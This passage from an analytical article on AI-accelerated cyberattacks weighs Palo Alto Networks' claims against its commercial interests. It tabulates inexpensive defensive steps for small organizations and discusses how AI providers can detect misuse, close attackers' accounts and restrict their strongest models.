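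Unit 42 had published much the same opinion in July, writing that "defenders already have the knowledge and capabilities" to deal with AI-enhanced attacks. Piazza added that existing processes and controls could mitigate them. But in late August, Sam Rubin, also of Unit 42, told reporters that organizations were "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly", according to CyberScoop. He said the defences they had built over years were not necessarily made for attacks at machine speed.

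These statements conflict less than they seem. Piazza was saying that effective measures exist, and an organization can know about a measure without having applied it everywhere. Palo Alto Networks found in February that preventable gaps materially helped the attackers in more than 90 percent of incidents. In several, protective software covered one part of a company but was missing or not working properly in another. Agents reduce the effort attackers need to find the neglected part.

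The 90 percent figure makes prevention sound easier than it is. After a break-in, investigators can nearly always find some measure that would have helped, but the company doesn't know in advance which one it will need, so it has to keep all of them working on every machine.

Basic practice is also weaker against unreported flaws, because there is no update to install. The best models can now find such flaws, and the agency's judgement covers only the attacks it had seen by November. If attackers start using unknown flaws widely, companies will depend more on limiting what an intruder can reach and on responding quickly.

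For now, the evidence supports doing the basics first, but some of the basics need automation. A company with thousands of machines can't install every urgent fix by hand within a day. The outside analyst quoted by eSecurity Planet took a similar view of the September case, saying that companies need to react faster but don't necessarily need a new idea of what threatens them.

### Palo Alto Networks' commercial interest

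Palo Alto Networks sells products or services that match most of its recommendations. Its Cortex products automate the work of a security operations centre, Prisma AIRS protects AI systems, and Prisma Browser is a secure browser of the kind the February report recommends. The report also advises companies to pay in advance for access to incident responders, a service Unit 42 offers.

The company particularly wants customers to replace separate security products with a single platform, a strategy it calls "platformization". Nichols and Heartfield wrote that this strategy was "built precisely for this moment". Asghar (2026) repeated the sales message in a news article for readers in the Middle East, *Palo Alto Networks’ Unit 42 Report Warns of AI-Accelerated Cyberattacks*. The article presented the February recommendations as parts of a "unified platform approach" and quoted only Rubin.

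In September, Palo Alto Networks launched Unit 42 Continuous Frontier AI Defense, a service that uses AI agents to look for a customer's weaknesses before attackers do. According to Inversor Latam's *Palo Alto Networks lanza un servicio de IA defensiva para neutralizar ciberataques* (2026), the service uses restricted models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Inversor Latam also reports that AI has shortened some intrusions by almost 97 percent, from weeks to hours.

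That percentage probably comes from the breach Unit 42 described three weeks earlier, since 10 hours is 97 percent less than two calendar weeks. If so, a rough estimate about one attack became a selling point for a product within a month.

Other companies have similar interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns that attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks and also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, which runs on the company's own Gemini models.

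Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in its advice, which is a reason to check it, but the company also investigates hundreds of break-ins a year and could be right about what would stop them. The British agency has nothing to sell, and its view supports the advice on updates and logins but offers no support for the 90 percent rule. Piazza's view that existing controls are adequate and the recommendation to confirm payments by phone also deserve some extra trust, because they bring in little revenue.

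The single platform is harder to assess. Combining evidence from different systems clearly helps investigators, but a company can do that without buying everything from one supplier. The February report has no figures comparing break-ins at companies that use one platform with break-ins at companies that use several products. Relying on one supplier also makes that supplier's flaws more serious. Palo Alto Networks had to correct some of its statistics because it had helped so many customers check whether attackers had exploited two 2024 flaws in its own firewall software.

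### What a small organization could do first

Much of this advice assumes that an organization has a SOC. Many small ones don't, probably including some of the municipal water utilities that attackers targeted in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 followed its summary of the Latin American attacks with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against them. A small organization can do a good deal before it buys any of them. The table lists five inexpensive steps, with known cases in which they would have made the criminals' work harder.

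| Step | How it helps | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Take administration pages off the public internet | Attackers can't guess the password to a page they can't reach | The 600 firewalls |
| Require a second login check or a passkey, starting with administrators, email and remote access | A guessed or stolen password is no longer enough | The 600 firewalls, and the semiconductor company attacked with Cairn |
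| Turn on automatic updates for everything that faces the internet | Known flaws close before most attackers try them | Cairn operations that used old flaws |
| Keep a backup that no ordinary network account can change | The organization can restore its files without paying | The firewall attacker, who targeted backup servers |
| Confirm payments and password resets by calling a known number | A convincing message is not enough | The fraudulent emails that EvilTokens drafts |

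The first two steps should take priority, because weak logins on exposed systems gave attackers access in some of the largest campaigns. Backups also need testing. Palo Alto Networks found that about 41 percent of extortion victims could restore their systems from backup without paying, but attackers had damaged backups in 26 percent of cases. Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen data, so it also helps to delete personal records the organization no longer needs.

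Small organizations should also check which outside services can reach their data. After attackers broke in through one company's sales software, the company found nearly 100 other services connected to its customer database. Many were unused or belonged to former employees. Disconnecting these takes little effort and removes routes that an intruder at a supplier could use.

An organization that can afford more could pay an outside firm to watch its systems at night. The firm could be allowed to isolate laptops immediately but required to call before touching essential systems. Even without such a firm, someone should have clear authority to disconnect the network and a printed list of people to call, including the national incident response team if there is one.

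In slides for universities on the website of RedIRIS, Spain's academic network, the presenters predicted that AI would shorten attacks from months to minutes. If an organization has nobody on duty overnight, a theft that night would be over by morning whether it took ten minutes or two hours. The organization therefore gains more from keeping attackers out, or from automatic isolation, than from a faster team.

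### What AI providers can do

AI providers can see things that victims can't, including what attackers ask a model to do. They can refuse requests, look for patterns across many sessions, close accounts and warn the targets. Anthropic did all of this against GTG-1002.

Closing an account can stop every attack that depends on it, so it does more against a long campaign than against a single theft. If an attacker targets two organizations a day, a provider that takes 14 days to notice will be too late for 28 of them, while one that notices within a day will be too late for two. Neither would prevent a 72-minute theft from the first target.

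The Mexican government breach shows how much harm a delay can allow. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and said its latest model was better at detecting misuse, but the attacker had already taken the records of 195 million taxpayers, according to VentureBeat.

Attackers can also switch providers. IT Brew reported that the attacker who went after more than 400 targets relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used Claude Code, and that there were signs of OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. If one company had closed the attacker's account, the attacker could have carried on with the others. Providers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did with other leading developers, but they can't cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

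Emerson described a rise in "token jacking", in which criminals use exposed credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense, potentially running up millions of dollars in charges. The requests appear to the provider to come from a legitimate customer, and closing the account would punish the victim. Spending limits and alerts for unusual use would help, but the customer often has to set them up.

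Providers can also mistake legitimate users for attackers. Security professionals ask models to find and exploit flaws in systems they have permission to test, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Blocking all such requests would deprive defenders of a useful tool, so providers may need to verify who their customers are and what they are allowed to test.

Providers can also give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic brought Palo Alto Networks and other technology companies together in Project Glasswing to use Claude Mythos to find and fix security flaws. CyberScoop reported that Unit 42 estimated attackers would have the same capabilities within a year. By August, Rubin was describing "early waves of this threat". A head start of a few months only helps organizations that install the fixes in that time.
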